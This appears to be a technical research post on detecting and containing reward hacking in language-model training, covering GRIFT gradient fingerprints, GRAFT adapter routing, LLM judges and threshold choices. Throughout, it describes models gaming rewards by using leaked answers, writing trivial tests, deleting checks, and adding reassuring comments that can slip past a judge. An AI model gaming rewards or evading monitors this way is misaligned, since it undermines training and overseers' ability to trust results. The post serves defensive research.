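The fallback, described earlier as a test of absorption, used no detector. It used the same pairs to initialise the two halves of a LoRA adapter in opposite directions. Resetting the hacking half after training reduced the hack rate from 52.9% to 19.5%.

If each of the 32 test prompts counts once, the true rate after ablation could be between about 9% and 35%. Training lasted 30 steps of about 32 attempts each, roughly 1,000 in total, and the final model solved 17.2% of the problems. Reversing the signs gave a similar hack rate, so the benefit may have come from removing half of what the adapter had learned, regardless of which half.

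The method may also have performed worse because it used LoRA adapters, which Ward and colleagues found less suitable for routing. A hacking direction might work better as a starting point for GRAFT's forget adapter, which would then respond to hacks before the first one was flagged. This would use the direction alongside labels instead of in place of them, and wassname did not try it.

### Gradient fingerprints

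Some hacks are hard to recognise from the text of an attempt. For instance, a prompt might leak the answer to a maths problem, and the model might then write a plausible solution that arrives at the leaked answer. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tried to detect such cases from the gradient that each answer produces. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

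1. Choose the five layers where the model's activations change most from one layer to the next.
2. Add LoRA adapters to those layers and compute the gradient of the text-prediction loss on the model's own reasoning, given the prompt.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Inspect the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

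An answer's score depends on how close its fingerprint is to each centre. In the experiments, a language model did the inspection in the last step, without being told what the loophole was.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. GRIFT scored around 0.8 on logic puzzles and code. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 on the puzzles and 0.1 on the code. TRACE, which tests whether a model can already give the answer when its reasoning is cut short, scored about 0.6 on both.

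On maths problems, GRIFT's F1 score was 0.77 after five training steps but fell to 0.16 after 20, when 92% of answers were hacks. The researchers attribute this to the clustering method, which tends to produce groups of similar size. That tendency can't fully explain the drop if the score measures how well GRIFT finds hacks, because flagging a random half of the answers would then score about 0.65. The same random flagging would score about 0.14 at finding honest answers, so the reported score may measure that instead.

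The make-up of the clusters is more useful for judging flags. These percentages come from a separate check in which the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one to see whether the model still solved the problem.

| Task and training step | Hacks among flagged answers | Hacks among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, step 5 | 64% | 20% |
| Maths, step 10 | 66% | 18% |
| Maths, step 15 | 77% | 25% |
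| Maths, step 20 | 96% | 53% |
| Code, steps 75 to 375 | 90–92% | 41–45% |

On code, the detector's flags were reliable, but it missed many hacks. Routing might work better than filtering with such a detector, because a filtered model would learn from the missed hacks at full strength. On maths, over a third of the early flags were wrong, and false alarms at that stage could train honest skills into the forget adapter before it had specialised in hacking.

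### From fingerprints to training

Wang and colleagues used GRIFT for filtering rather than routing. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers, kept the correct ones that GRIFT classified as honest, and fine-tuned the model on those. They then tested Qwen2.5-3B on problems where a leaked answer could not help.

| Training | Maths solved honestly | Code solved honestly |
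|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on randomly chosen answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |

GRIFT helped on both tasks but closed less than half of the gap to a model trained without the loophole. In maths, about 12% of the answers it selected still failed the check for hacking.

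Routing would be convenient to try here because the sampled answers are a fixed dataset. A developer could compute the fingerprints once and use the supervised version of GRAFT, so that the answers GRIFT rejects update only the forget adapter. Comparing this with GRIFT's own filtering would show whether routing the rejected answers is more useful than leaving them out of training.

Using GRIFT to flag every attempt during reinforcement learning would be harder. The paper reports an average runtime of 2.82 minutes per answer. At that speed, one of GRAFT's Countdown-Code batches, with 1,024 target attempts, would take 48 hours of processing. The 2.82-minute figure seems too high for a single gradient in a model of this size and may refer to a larger set of answers, but a developer would need to establish the actual runtime before using GRIFT this way.

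The clusters also change as the model learns. On the logic puzzles, a third cluster had appeared by step 25, and the F1 score had fallen from 83% at step 10 to 77%. A developer would need to repeat the clustering and inspection throughout training. Each repeat means reading only 32 answers, but a new kind of hack could still end up in the cluster labelled honest.

### Rules and language-model judges

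All of GRAFT's reinforcement-learning results come from much simpler detectors that followed fixed rules, such as checking for certain words. Ward and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a developer would probably use a language model as a judge.

A judge can recognise hacks that nobody has written a rule for, which should improve coverage. But it also raises false alarms, and which hacks it misses may depend on how they are presented. For example, it might miss a hard-coded answer more often when there is a reassuring comment above it. Routing gives the model no extra reward for adding the comment. If the model adds it anyway and the judge misses the hack, though, the hack will update the retain adapter, and the forget adapter may not have learned to recognise it from the hacks that were caught.

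The Qwen3-32B experiment comes closer to using a judge, since a language model decided which records contained hacking. But the labelled 20% were a random sample of those records, so the experiment provides little evidence about a judge that tends to miss subtler cases.

### Where to set the threshold

Because routing may tolerate more misses than filtering, a developer could set a higher threshold and reserve flags for the clearer cases.

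The general-purpose probe that Wong and colleagues used for penalties illustrates the choice. Suppose it checks 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are hacks, with the error rates they measured at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Precision | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 26 | 6 | 81% | 174 |
| Main | 102 | 77 | 57% | 98 |
| Loose | 176 | 318 | 36% | 24 |

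A filter with the loose threshold leaves 24 hacks in the training data but throws away 40% of the honest attempts. Routing with the strict threshold sends less than 1% of the honest attempts to the forget adapter alone, but lets 174 hacks update both adapters. Routing would do no more damage than the loose filter if the deployed model learned less than 14% (24/174) of what an ordinary model would learn from each missed hack. In the bilingual experiment, leakage was at most 2% for the largest model when the detector missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Nobody has measured leakage for reward hacking, and this probe would miss 87% of the hacks at the strict threshold.

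A strict threshold could also make the detector systematically miss subtle hacks, because the hacks with the highest scores are probably the most blatant. The experiments with 10% recall do not test this, because Ward and colleagues lowered recall by dropping flags at random. Human reviewers could reduce the risk by reading a random sample of the attempts below the threshold and flagging the hacks they find. Even a small sample would give the forget adapter some examples of what the detector misses.

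Shilov and colleagues suggest comparing thresholds by plotting a detector's recall and false-positive rate at each one as a curve on their grid of results. Each point on the grid shows the difference in English loss and in Spanish loss between SGTM and filtering, so a developer could see which thresholds favour routing and what drawbacks it has there. Another task would need its own grid, and therefore another set of small training runs.

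The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than recall. In an anchor environment where hacking is impossible, every flag is a false alarm, so the developer can count false alarms without labels. The estimate will carry over to an environment where hacking is possible only if honest work looks similar in both. Measuring recall requires finding hacks that the detector did not flag. Ward and colleagues used 19 known hacks and 150 labelled records to calibrate the instructions for the judge that scored their Qwen3-32B models, and counted a score of 0.8 or more as a hack. A set like this can reveal only missed hacks of the kinds it contains.

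SGTM also needs a strict threshold for its confidently harmless class, but GRAFT doesn't if it has a separate anchor environment where hacking is impossible.

### Using penalties and routing together

Ward and colleagues suggested using some detectors for penalties and others for routing, but did not test this. A natural division is to penalise with a detector that catches nearly every form of a hack and to route with one that has known gaps. In Countdown-Code, for example, comparing the files before and after would suit a penalty, while a rule that recognises only trivial tests would be safer for routing.

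The two uses can interfere, because a penalty changes which hacks the model produces. Suppose one detector penalises trivial tests and another routes attempts that change the arithmetic problem, but neither flags attempts that delete the check on the numbers. The penalty again discourages trivial tests. If the model switches to deleting the check, the routing detector will flag almost nothing, and the forget adapter won't learn much about hacking. A penalty is therefore safest when the routing detectors cover the hacks the model is likely to try next.

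A developer with only one detector can combine the methods by penalising flagged anchor attempts, as Ward and colleagues did in the toy tasks. Without target attempts, this would be ordinary training with a penalty. Adding target attempts reduces the retain adapter's exposure to the detector's blind spot, but a smaller share of the training then goes to the configuration that the developer will deploy.

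Although only a fifth of the attempts in those tasks were anchors, they could still reward hacks that the detector missed. Before training, 6.4% of the model's answers to the object questions contained "indeed", the word the detector misses, but no word it catches. That is about two answers in a group of 32, and in the anchor attempts these earned an extra 0.1 reward with no penalty. Yet the deployed models hardly ever hacked. Something in the routed updates probably counteracted the extra reward, but the experiment does not show what, or how large the share of penalised anchors could become before the model learned to hack undetected.

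A hack-free anchor environment removes this exposure, but one may be difficult to find for a realistic task. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier versions of the task, where a developer might be able to verify that no hack is possible. The retain adapter would then train on these easier versions and learn the harder problems from unflagged attempts.
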